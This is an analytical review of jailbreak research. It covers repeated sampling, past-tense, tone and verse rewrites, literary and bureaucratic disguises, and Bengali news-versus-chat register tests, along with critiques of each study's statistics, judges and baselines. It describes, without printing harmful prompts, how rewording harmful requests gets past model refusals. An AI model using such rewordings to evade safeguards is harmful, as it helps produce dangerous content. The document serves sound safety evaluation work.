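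In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two shape parameters, α and β. After a large number of tries *N*, the ASR is then approximately

1 − *c* × *N*^(−α)

where *c* is a constant that depends on α and β. If all requests had the same chance of success, each further try would shrink the share of requests still unbroken by the same factor. Under the Beta model the share shrinks much more slowly. With α = 0.4, for example, doubling the number of tries removes only about a quarter of it. From 100 tries per request, the researchers' preferred version of the method predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

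The spread can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1 mini, an attack based on simple alterations to the text had a lower ASR than another attack after one try but a higher ASR after 15.

A fair test of new wording must therefore compare it with plain requests sent equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one unsafe answer for 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. Different judges scored the two results, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, but the small difference shows how effective plain repetition can be.

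*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) later ran the comparison that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not, repeating the same 100 JailbreakBench requests unchanged. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to 7% of them within 15 tries, 8% within 36 and 11% within 80. Repeating the plain requests would thus explain only a few points of the rise to 88%. The new wording mattered far more, and repetition added to its effect.

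The evidence that tense itself made a large difference is much weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 than for GPT-4o. With the requests unchanged, GPT-3.5 reached 56% within 15 tries and 63% within 36, not far below the 74% that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached with past-tense rewrites. Llama 3 reached 22% and 26% with unchanged requests, and Llama 3 8B reached 27% with past-tense rewrites. These comparisons are rough because Luo and Han used a different judge, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave Llama 3 additional instructions that encourage refusal. The two studies' results also differ for plain requests to GPT-3.5, with 0% in one and 46% within five tries in the other.

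### R2D2 and the limits of one kind of adversarial training

R2D2, the model with the highest attack success rate in the past-tense test, had gone through adversarial training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created it in *HarmBench* to withstand GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request.

A full GCG search took about 20 minutes per request, too long to repeat throughout training. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 requests with attack strings attached. At each of 500 training steps they drew eight from the pool, improved their strings with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model, and then updated the model. They replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the strings varied. The update reduced the sum of three quantities:

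- −log(1 − *P*(target)), which is small when the model is unlikely to give the agreeable answer that the attack aims for;
- −log *P*(refusal), which is small when the model is likely to give a fixed refusal;
- the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

GCG attacks succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the most resistant existing models. R2D2 gave unsafe answers to 23% of direct requests, but to 98% when each request could be rewritten in the past tense up to 20 times.

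The 5.9% and 98% figures come from different requests and judges. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the figure was 56% for the past tense and 65% for the future tense. R2D2 was also the weakest of the models on direct requests. More importantly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the same model without adversarial training, so we can't tell how the training affected its robustness to the past tense. R2D2 might have done even worse without it. The result shows that a model can strongly resist one optimised attack and still be very weak against a simple change of wording, but it does not show that adversarial training was useless or harmful here.

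Mazeika and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this pattern. Their training lowered the success rate of every attack they tried, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including two in which a language model writes and revises requests in ordinary prose. They suggested that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

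Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to repair the weakness. They made 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, paired each with a short refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs and ordinary conversations. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR, up to 20 rewrites | Over-refusal |
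|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. Depending on that number, the model could refuse 6% or 61% of the harmless requests. The 2% mix offered the best compromise, since the model trained on it had a slightly lower ASR than Llama 3 8B and refused far fewer harmless requests (6% against 19%).

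With only 50 test requests, a true success rate of up to about 6% could still produce the zeros in the table. The rewrites for training and testing came from the same method, so the experiment does not show whether the training would help with past-tense questions that people write themselves. The researchers also did not report over-refusal on harmless questions in the past tense. A model that had learned to refuse questions about how people used to do things would get a low ASR in this test, but it would also refuse harmless questions about history.

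The researchers nevertheless controlled part of the training data, so the experiment provides some of the evidence that explanations based on mismatched generalisation usually lack. Training the model to refuse a few hundred other requests written in the missing style closed most of the gap. This fits the idea that the model's original safety training contained few such examples, although OpenAI has not published that data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast the result with earlier findings that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but differently in two tenses, though they did not examine the models' internal representations.

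### How later models respond to the past tense

The main experiment tested models from 2023 and 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest. The o1 models in the table were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a request in writing before they answer. Their ASR was about as high as GPT-4o's, but their answers were often vaguer. Some, for example, gave general advice on how to write a text instead of the text itself. OpenAI's separate filters in front of the o1 models shared this weakness to the past tense, blocking an average of 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

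In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) put 60 questions to each model in about 20 variations, including the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the variations but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while it worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Purely stylistic changes had little effect on the two Claude models.

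OpenAI gives no separate ASR for the past tense, so these findings are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages. Its automatic grader also made many mistakes, especially on the Claude models, which often redirected a request instead of refusing it. A past-tense question can also be reasonable. In one published example, both Claude models answered a historical question about racism with an account of discriminatory laws, propaganda and pseudoscience and a note on why this history matters, much of which could appear in a school textbook.

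According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI still used refusal training for o3 and used its newer safety method for GPT-5 Thinking, so the newer method does not explain o3's better result. GPT-5 came out too late for the joint test, as did all the leading models of 2026. The 2025 results show that the weakness persisted in later models than those in which researchers first found it, and that it varied widely between models of the same period.

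### Eleven tones of voice

A writer can also change a request's tone without changing its tense. "I'm so worried about ruining breakfast, how long should the egg boil?" asks for the same information as the plain question but sounds anxious. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones, including polite, flattering, compassionate, sad, scolding and threatening. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They put each request into every tone in two ways, by placing it inside a fixed text and by having GPT-4.1 rewrite it freely.

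The 16 models they tested included Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. The HarmBench ASR of Llama 3.2 3B rose the most, by 57.5 points, from 7.0% for the original requests to 64.5% for the free rewrites. Larger models were not always safer. On the same requests, the ASR of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% to 63.0%, while that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 2.5% to 19.5%. The ASR of Qwen2.5 72B rose from 1.5% to 7.0%.

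The results for individual tones are very different. Averaged over the 16 models, each tone had an attack success rate between 2.3% and 13.8% on HarmBench.

| HarmBench requests, average over 16 models | ASR |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 10.4% |
| All eleven tones, fixed texts | 19.8% |
| All eleven tones, free rewrites | 36.1% |
| Most successful single tone (curious) | 13.8% |
| Average single tone | 7.4% |
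| Least successful single tone (passive-aggressive) | 2.3% |

The 36.1% is higher than the result for the most successful tone, so it cannot be an average over the tones. Panda and Rai define the ASR as the share of responses judged unsafe, but in their figures for each model, a request very probably counts as failed if any of its eleven versions draws an unsafe answer. The HarmBench figures are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a count of 200 requests; counting all 2,200 answers would almost certainly have produced other decimals. Panda and Rai also write that the rises show "at least one linguistic style" getting past a model's safeguards. The figures could instead come from picking the most successful tone for each model, but that too would be a best result out of eleven.

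A single change of tone had a small effect, and often made the request less successful. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones had a higher ASR on HarmBench than the original wording. On MultiJail, the tones averaged 4.7%, close to the original's 4.9%, but on JailbreakHub they averaged 11.3%, far below the original's 32.1%. These comparisons are valid only if Panda and Rai calculated both sets of results from the same answers. Panda and Rai also do not say whether the figures for single tones include the fixed texts, the free rewrites or both.

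Tone still affected which requests succeeded. On HarmBench, the ASR was 10.4% with the original wording and 13.2% with the fearful tone, but only 3.5% of requests succeeded in both versions. The fearful tone therefore added 9.7 points from requests that had failed in their original wording and lost 6.9 points from requests that had succeeded. This is why combining several tones achieves a much higher ASR than using any one of them.

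The same formula for repeated tries applies here. If each tone succeeded 7.4% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of eleven tones would succeed on 57% of the requests (1 − 0.926¹¹). The free rewrites succeeded on 36%. We would expect such a gap if some requests and some models were much easier than others. Panda and Rai turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the extra tries differed only in their wording.

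Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over eleven tries. Panda and Rai compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with two human annotators on 400 answers, and the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of them as unsafe. If such mistakes occurred independently at that rate, a model that answered all eleven versions of every request safely would still count as having failed on about 15% of requests. Mistakes on similar answers probably occur together, so the real effect should be smaller. However, the comparison used only answers to the original requests, so the judge's accuracy on answers to the emotional versions is unknown.

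The single-tone figures thus describe the average case, and the combined figure describes the worst case over 11 tones. Trying many natural wordings and keeping the one that works is a weak form of search. It uses the model's responses only to decide when to stop, while an optimised attack uses them to choose the next wording. Each rewrite is still an unoptimised shift, but an ASR based on the best of 11 or 20 rewrites measures the shift and the search together.

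### Rewriting requests in a neutral style

Panda and Rai also tested a defence that does not require retraining the model. GPT-4.1 rewrites each request in a neutral style, keeping its meaning, before the request reaches the model. The table shows the average ASR over the 16 models.

| Requests | Original wording | Eleven tones, free rewrites | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
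| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

The defence lowered the ASR to about the level of the original requests on HarmBench, somewhat above that level on MultiJail, and far below it on JailbreakHub. One possible reason for the low ASR on JailbreakHub is that the set comes from a collection of jailbreaks found online, and a neutral rewrite may remove misleading material already in the original requests.

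Panda and Rai argue that the drop is evidence that style itself, rather than some side effect of rewording, causes the unsafe answers. Their argument depends on whether they tested eleven neutral versions of each request or only one, which they do not report. If they tested eleven, the comparison is fair and the defence works well. If they tested only one, the drop on HarmBench from 36.1% to 11.0% may come largely from fewer tries, since a single emotional version succeeded only 7.4% of the time on average.

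The test was also easy for the defence, because the model that removed the tones had written the free rewrites. Panda and Rai acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could look for wordings that still work after the defence rewrites them.

They did not test the defence on harmless requests, so its effect on over-refusal and on the quality of ordinary answers is unknown. Tone often carries information that a good answer needs. If someone writes in panic that a friend has swallowed the wrong pills, a neutral version might read like a general question about medication, and the model might miss the emergency. A person who asks for help with the tone of an apology or a letter of condolence could also get a poor answer, because the rewrite may alter the text they want help with.

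## Verse and other literary forms

Turning a request into a poem changes its vocabulary, word order, rhythm, layout and length, and usually makes it less direct, whereas a change of tense or tone leaves most of the request intact. Icaro Lab, a research group of the company DexAI that works with Sapienza University of Rome, has run two large tests of literary rewrites, one on verse and one on five other forms. In both tests, the lab sent each rewritten request to a model once, so the attack success rates (ASRs) are average-case figures, without the repeated tries that complicate the results for tense and tone.

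The idea of testing poetry came from optimised attacks, which add strings of characters to a request. In *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW, the researcher Federico Pierucci compares these strings to experimental poetry because both surprise the reader. His team wanted to know whether poetry could have a similar effect without optimisation.

### Twenty poems and 1,200 rewrites

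In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. They first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each conveying a harmful request through metaphor, imagery or a short story. The poems concern computer attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and AI systems escaping human control.

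For a larger test, the researchers took 1,200 English requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 categories of harm equally. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request once as a poem, following one fixed instruction and using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded rewrites that no longer fitted their category of harm, which were under 1% of the total. Each model received the requests in both prose and verse, which produced about 60,000 answers.

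The models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the hand-written poems. The average attack success rate on the AILuminate requests was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. The increase varied greatly between developers.

| Developer | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62.2 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 56.9 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 48.8 |
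| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46.2 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 |

The topic of the request mattered much less. The ASR in verse was highest for privacy violations, where it rose from 8.1% to 52.8%, and lowest for sexual content, where it rose from 11.9% to 36.5%. Verse therefore seems to weaken refusal across kinds of harm. The gap between developers suggests that some companies' safety measures work far better against verse than others', but the study cannot identify which measures are responsible. The researchers used each company's default settings, so the results may reflect filters around a model as well as its refusal training.

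ASR varied more by topic among the hand-written poems. It averaged 78% for computer attacks, 68% for AI systems escaping control, 53% for weapons and 44% for manipulation. But each average covers only three to seven poems, so one unusually effective poem could change it a lot.

### How reliable the labels and figures are

Three judge models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. People inspected answers on which the judges disagreed. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, so they judged their own answers, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the poems.

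As a further check, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the answers. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these labels and the judges' labels, but give no figure for it. In their introduction, they describe the human sample as 5% of all answers, although 600 is 1% of 60,000.

Their definition of an unsafe answer included any compliant engagement with a harmful request, whereas SORRY-Bench counts empty agreement as a refusal. Some of the unsafe answers to poems may therefore have been of little practical use.

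Still, mistakes by the judges are very unlikely to explain the whole increase, although its exact size is less certain. If the true ASR had stayed at 8.08% in verse and the judges had caught every unsafe answer, they would have had to wrongly flag 38% of the safe answers (34.99 ÷ 91.92) to arrive at 43.07%. The human check should have exposed errors on that scale.

Some of the paper's statements conflict with each other or with its tables. The abstract gives increases in the ASR of "up to 18 times", but the introduction gives "up to three times". The only model that fits the higher figure is Qwen3-Max, whose ASR rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The lower figure is too small for seven of the nine developers. The best single summary is the ratio of the overall averages, which is about 5.3.

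Bisconti and colleagues also write that verse reduced refusal in all the models, and that Anthropic's models had a consistently low ASR. Their tables conflict with both claims, and are more reliable because they agree with the averages. In the tables, the ASR of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the AILuminate requests fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse, and the ASRs of the three Claude models on the hand-written poems were 10%, 35% and 45%.

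### What the hand-written poems can show

The 62% ASR for the hand-written poems, which has attracted much attention, is the weaker result because Bisconti and colleagues give no ASR for the same 20 requests in prose. Without that baseline, the effect of the verse can't be measured, since some of the requests might have drawn unsafe answers in any form.

It is also unclear whether the team selected the 20 poems from a larger number they had tried. Bisconti and colleagues call the poems "curated", and one table heading refers to the "Top 20", which could mean that they kept the best of a larger set. However, they write that they did not adapt the poems to particular models. Pierucci told DW that the team wrote the first 20 poems themselves and that these were more effective than the machine-written ones. He did not mention any discarded drafts. If the team chose the poems for their success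 on the tested models, the 62% partly reflects that selection and overstates how well a new poem would work.

Pierucci took the difference between the hand-written and machine-written poems as a sign that people are still better poets than machines. The Claude models, for example, had an average ASR of 30% on the hand-written poems and 5% on the machine-written ones. But the two sets contain different requests, and some of the hand-written poems are in Italian, so the writer's skill is only one possible reason for the difference. A fair comparison would have people and a model turn the same requests into verse.

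### Which part of a poem matters

Poems tend to be figurative, but verse and figurative language can occur separately. The earlier verse about boiling an egg is quite literal, since it uses the word "egg" and contains a plain question about how long to wait. The same question can also be figurative in prose: "How long must the little moon stay in the storm if its sun is to remain soft?"

A researcher could therefore write each request in four versions: literal prose, figurative prose, literal verse and figurative verse. Comparing literal prose with literal verse would measure the effect of verse, and comparing literal prose with figurative prose would measure the effect of figurative language. The fourth version would show whether the two effects strengthen each other. Bisconti and colleagues compared only the original prose with poems that could combine metaphor, rhythm and indirectness,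 and they acknowledge that they did not separate these features.

In *Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs*, the Brazilian linguist João Queiroz (2026) objects that the study treats poetry as a single property and does not vary metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech. He also points out that it does not control for complexity of vocabulary, so the models might be reacting to unusual language in general.

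Icaro Lab has since tried to separate some of these features, using only Qwen3-14B. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) first measured an attack success rate of 10.44% on AILuminate requests in prose and 46.92% on versions in verse. They then removed individual poetic features from poems that had drawn unsafe answers, and added the same features to prose requests the model had refused. They tested each feature on 30 pairs of poems and prose requests.

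Removing the rhyme scheme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven, openly harmful words had also been replaced to make the rhyme work. When the researchers deliberately moved such words from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed consistently, while changes to more neutral vocabulary had no such effect. They concluded that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient, and that the unsafe answers came from a build-up of irregular style and less explicit vocabulary.

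The importance of vocabulary is consistent with Golchin and Wetter's finding that common safety tests rely heavily on incriminating words. If refusal training data also rely on them, a model may learn to react to those words more than to the purpose of a request. Any rewrite that avoids them could then get a harmful request past the model, whether or not it is a poem.

The evidence on individual devices is much weaker. Changing one device altered the outcome for about 16% of the samples on average, or roughly 5 in 30. Almost any rewording of a request can change some outcomes. In Panda and Rai's tests of tone, for example, the fearful tone changed the outcome for 16.6% of requests, counting changes in both directions. Sorokoletova and colleagues report no comparison with neutral rewording, so some of the changes they found may have had little to do with poetry.

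Two other differences between the prose and the poems could have raised the ASR. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long, and the published instruction asked the rewriting model to disguise the request as well as put it into verse. Bisconti and colleagues say their own instruction required faithful preservation of the request and ruled out any optimisation. Both teams had DeepSeek-R1 put AILuminate requests into verse. If they used the same instruction, the rise from 8.08% to 43.07% measures the effect of disguise as well as of verse.

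Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested 20 requests in both prose and verse, and labelled the answers by hand. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. The poems may be the original hand-written ones, since there are as many of them and they cover the same four topics. Twenty requests are far too few to show that verse has no effect. But the model already failed on 30% of the prose requests, so a high ASR on poems means little without the result for prose.

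### Whether the model recognises a poem

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request written as a poem because it does not detect the poetic form, or because it detects the form but not the harm. Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for evidence in the model's attention, a set of numbers that measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text when it writes the next one. They recorded attention over the first 50 pieces of each answer and reduced it to 72 averages, such as how much attention went to figurative language early in the answer.

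They then trained simple classifiers on these averages. One classifier distinguished requests in verse from requests in prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse, where guessing would give roughly 50%. The researchers concluded that the model processes poems and prose differently, and that this difference is largely separate from what determines whether an answer is safe.

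The first result is less surprising than it may seem, because poems are longer and punctuated differently, and attention to punctuation was the classifier's strongest clue. The classifier can therefore detect verse from fairly superficial traces, and its success does not show that the model has any concept of a poem. The weak prediction of safety is also hard to interpret, because attention is only one part of the model's computation and, as the researchers suggest, the decision to refuse may take place elsewhere.

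### Five other literary and scholarly forms

For the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai and colleagues again started with AILuminate requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them in five forms:

- a cyberpunk tale;
- a document in dense bureaucratic language;
- a fragmented text that needs interpretation;
- a theological debate in the style of medieval scholars;
- a memoir written as a stream of consciousness.

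None of the five is verse. The resulting set has 7,047 items. Most of the 31 models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026.

The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests, compared with 36.83% of those rewritten as stream of consciousness and 64.68% of those rewritten as theological debate. The rates for the other forms fell between those two. The paper reports two overall rates for the rewritten requests, 55.75% and 55.14%, and two corresponding gaps from the original requests, 51.9 and 51.3 percentage points. The 55.75% is the plain average of the 31 models' rates, so it is easier to check. The 55.14% probably comes from pooling all the answers, which gives more weight to models with more labelled answers.

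The ASR on rewritten requests again varied widely between developers, from 16.7% for Anthropic and 29.2% for MiniMax to about 42% for OpenAI and Qwen and above 65% for several others. Moonshot AI had the largest increase over the original requests, at 72.5 points. The ASR varied very little between the three broad areas of risk, at 57.5% for weapons of mass destruction, 56.5% for computer attacks and 54.7% for manipulation. Among narrower categories, advice on elections had the highest ASR, at 69.0%.

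The figures for each model in each category of harm rest on small samples. Nearly all are multiples of about 1/46, so each probably comes from around 45 answers, and each model's overall ASR from around 700. A result of 0% on 45 answers, such as Claude Opus 4.6's for weapons, is compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

Each rewritten text also comes with an interpretation task that hides the real goal, and the task differs from form to form. The theological debate may have had a higher ASR than the stream of consciousness because of its style, its task or a combination of the two. To separate the effects of style and task, researchers would need to test the five forms without the tasks, and the tasks with plain prose.

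Some models were tested in both of Icaro Lab's studies, and their results suggest that the added task matters. The ASR of gpt-oss-120b was 8.9% on the AILuminate requests in verse and 55.6% on the benchmark, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.6% and 25.5%. A model can resist verse well and still fail on a literary form that comes with an analytical task. The literary forms, the rewriting model and two of the three judges also differed between the studies, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

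The judges had less information in the benchmark. Under the published instruction, they see the model's answer but not the original request, and must choose "unsafe" when in doubt. A judge that sees only an interpretation of an invented theological text cannot compare it with the original request. Human review was also more limited. People reviewed answers that had no majority among the three judges or were marked as uncertain, but three votes between two labels always produce a majority, so only a mark of uncertainty could lead to a review. Unlike the poetry study, the paper reports no separate comparison with human labels. The gap of 51.9 points is too large to dismiss as judge error, but the ASR of 55.75% is less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

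### Model size and figurative language

Bisconti and colleagues found that larger models in some families had a higher ASR than smaller ones, although larger models usually understand more and might be expected to recognise a disguised request better. On the 1,200 requests in verse, the ASR was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise had a lower ASR than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

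The GPT-5 models came in the same order on the hand-written poems, with failure rates of 0%, 5% and 10%, but these rates represent only zero, one and two failures out of 20 poems. With two failures in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the evidence for this order comes mainly from the larger test.

In other model families, the smaller model did not do better. OpenAI publishes the sizes of its two gpt-oss models, and the one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had an ASR of 23.3% in verse, compared with 8.9% for the one with 120 billion. Bisconti and colleagues include the Grok models among those where the smaller one did better, but Grok 4 Fast had a slightly higher ASR than Grok 4 on the rewritten requests and a clearly higher one on the hand-written poems.

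Later tests with other literary forms also gave mixed results on model size. In Galisai and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini had a lower ASR than GPT-5.4 (22.5% against 30.2%), but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a higher one than Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.5% against 73.2%). The results table omits GPT-5.4 nano, which is listed among the tested models and would have been a useful third size to compare, and includes MiniMax M2.7, which is not listed. Size also made little difference to the harmful tales in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). Small models had an ASR of 66.4% and large ones 71.8%, although the table covers only the ten best-performing prompts.

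So the advantage of small models holds in only a few model families. Models in a family can also differ in their safety training, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their Claude and GPT-5 models.

Bisconti and colleagues offer two main explanations for why smaller models did better in some families. A small model may not understand what the poem is asking for, and so cannot give a harmful answer, as Wei and colleagues saw with encoded text. Alternatively, it may recognize that the input is odd and refuse out of caution. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that larger models have learned from more literature, and that a literary way of responding may override their refusal training.

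The first two explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Test | If the model doesn't understand the poem | If the model is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to restate the poem's request in plain prose | It often gets the request wrong | It usually gets the request right, unless it refuses |
| Sort its safe answers to harmful poems | Many are harmless but miss the point | Most are refusals |
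| Give it harmless requests in verse | It tries to answer but often misunderstands | It refuses many of them |

Neither of Icaro Lab's two large studies reports such tests. Both count harmless misunderstandings as safe, along with refusals, so a low ASR does not show that a model refused. One of the poetry study's examples of a safe answer is a vague comment on the poem's metaphor. The studies also included no harmless requests in the same forms, so they did not measure over-refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5's lower ASR on verse than on prose would be consistent with a general caution towards poems, but only a measurement of over-refusal could confirm this.

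If small models are safe only because they misunderstand poems, later models should become less safe as they get better at understanding figurative language, unless their refusal training improves too. Safety that comes from caution could last as models improve, but cautious models would also refuse people who write poems for harmless reasons.

### Other languages, criticism and later models

There is very little evidence on other languages. Bisconti and colleagues used Italian only for some of their hand-written poems and give no separate results for it. Queiroz argues that Portuguese deserves its own tests because it has a flexible word order and strong traditions of sung and improvised verse. He proposes an experiment that varies syllable count, stress and rhythm in a controlled way, but has not run it. He also suggests that refusal might be weaker in Portuguese simply because models may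 have seen fewer safety examples in it.

Queiroz also suggests that experimental prose like that of James Joyce or Gertrude Stein could be more effective than verse, because models may be less able to recognise it. The nearest test so far is the stream-of-consciousness memoirs in the benchmark of Galisai and colleagues, which had the lowest ASR of the five forms. This is some evidence against his suggestion, but a language model wrote those memoirs, and they are probably closer to ordinary prose than *Finnegans Wake* is.

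Icaro Lab has withheld the harmful poems for safety reasons. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security) that the researchers should release their data. Queiroz makes a similar complaint, and adds that using language models both to write the poems and to judge the answers makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Other researchers can still test the general claim with their own poems, but they cannot check whether the original poems preserved the requests or how much the verse disguised them.

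All the measurements of verse described here, including the later one on Qwen3-14B, come from the same laboratory. They all tested changes of style that researchers constructed, rather than poems that people had chosen to send to a chat assistant. Galisai and colleagues tested newer models, but not with verse, and neither of the two large studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

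## News prose, official language and chat

Many people write news reports, official letters and text messages, so tests of these registers come closer to measuring a natural shift in style than tests of verse or other literary forms. The most detailed so far is BanglaSafe, a Bengali benchmark that Islam and colleagues published in August 2026. Models gave unsafe answers much more often to requests in news prose than to matching requests in chat language. However, the two versions also suggested different reasons for asking, so register may account for only part of the gap.

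### Why Bengali suits the question

Some languages have a high variety for formal occasions and one or more low varieties for everyday speech, which linguists call diglossia. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) lists Arabic, Swiss German, Haitian Creole and Tamil as examples, and Islam and colleagues count Bengali as well. In such a language, a change of register can affect much more of a sentence than it usually does in English. BanglaSafe's chat requests use familiar words for "you", colloquial verb endings and some English, while its news requests avoid addressing the reader and stay almost entirely in Bengali script. Both registers are ordinary, and a student in Dhaka may read a newspaper in one and text a friend in the other.

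The test doesn't cover the full range of Bengali. Its news requests use the verb forms of cholito, the modern standard language, but not those of sadhu, an older literary variety.

### How the test worked

The 879 requests cover 17 kinds of harm, each tied to a Bangladeshi law or another documented source. A native speaker wrote 309 of them, using court reports, newspapers and the case files of human rights organisations. For the other 570, Claude Opus 4.7 put 114 cases into each of five conditions, and native speakers checked every line. The conditions are:

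- direct English, a plain question;
- English with an institutional persona, such as a university researcher;
- Bengali news prose, in the style of the country's leading newspapers and with the framing of a report;
- official Bengali, in which the writer belongs to a named organisation and cites laws;
- Bengali chat, in which the writer asks a friend for help or describes a personal emergency.

Islam and colleagues sent each request once to 18 models from nine developers, with randomness turned off, and collected 15,822 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge, sorting the answers into refusals, answers that only discussed law or policy, partly harmful answers and fully harmful ones. A partly harmful answer names methods or channels but gives no exact instructions.

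Two native speakers classified 143 of the machine-drafted requests by register and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.915. They agreed on whether a request was culturally authentic in only 51.7% of cases. The researchers attribute this to different views on mixing English words into Bengali, which is standard practice in Bangladesh. Even so, the labels are better evidence that the registers differ than that people would write these requests.

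### News prose and chat

| Condition | Requests | Partly or fully harmful answers | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 173 | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English with institutional persona | 165 | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali news prose | 174 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Official Bengali | 177 | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| Bengali chat | 190 | 45.8% | 7.7% |

When partly harmful answers were counted as unsafe, news prose had the highest attack success rate (ASR) and chat the lowest. The conditions contain slightly different sets of requests, so the fairest comparison uses only requests found in both. On these requests, the ASR was 17.0 points higher for news prose than for chat, and it was higher in 17 of the 18 models.

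Switching from direct English to Bengali news prose raised the ASR by 13.0 points. The switch changed both the language and the framing, because the English version is a plain question rather than a news report. Islam and colleagues attribute the increase to language, but the test had no English news version to separate the two effects. Bengali chat had a lower ASR than direct English, which suggests that the models were not generally less safe in Bengali.

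The institutional persona mattered much less. Adding it to a direct English request raised the ASR by 2.9 points. The researchers also list a 4.4-point difference as an effect of authority, but this compares English and Bengali requests that both have an institutional persona, so it is better read as an effect of language. It is also only a third of the 13.0-point difference in the comparison that also adds the news framing.

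The ranking changes if only fully harmful answers count. About half of all answers to news requests were partly harmful, so the ASR of news prose falls to 13.5%, below the 18.7% of direct English but still above the 7.7% of chat. News prose is therefore riskier than chat under both counts, but whether it is riskier than direct English depends on how serious a partly harmful answer is.

### A request that looks like an assignment

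Islam and colleagues think that the models treat a request written in news prose as a journalism task. Asked about a crime this way, a model writes an article about it and includes the harmful details in the report. To check this, one of the researchers read 200 partly or fully harmful answers to news requests. Of these, 194 adopted the newspaper framing, with features such as invented bylines, section headings and quotations from experts.

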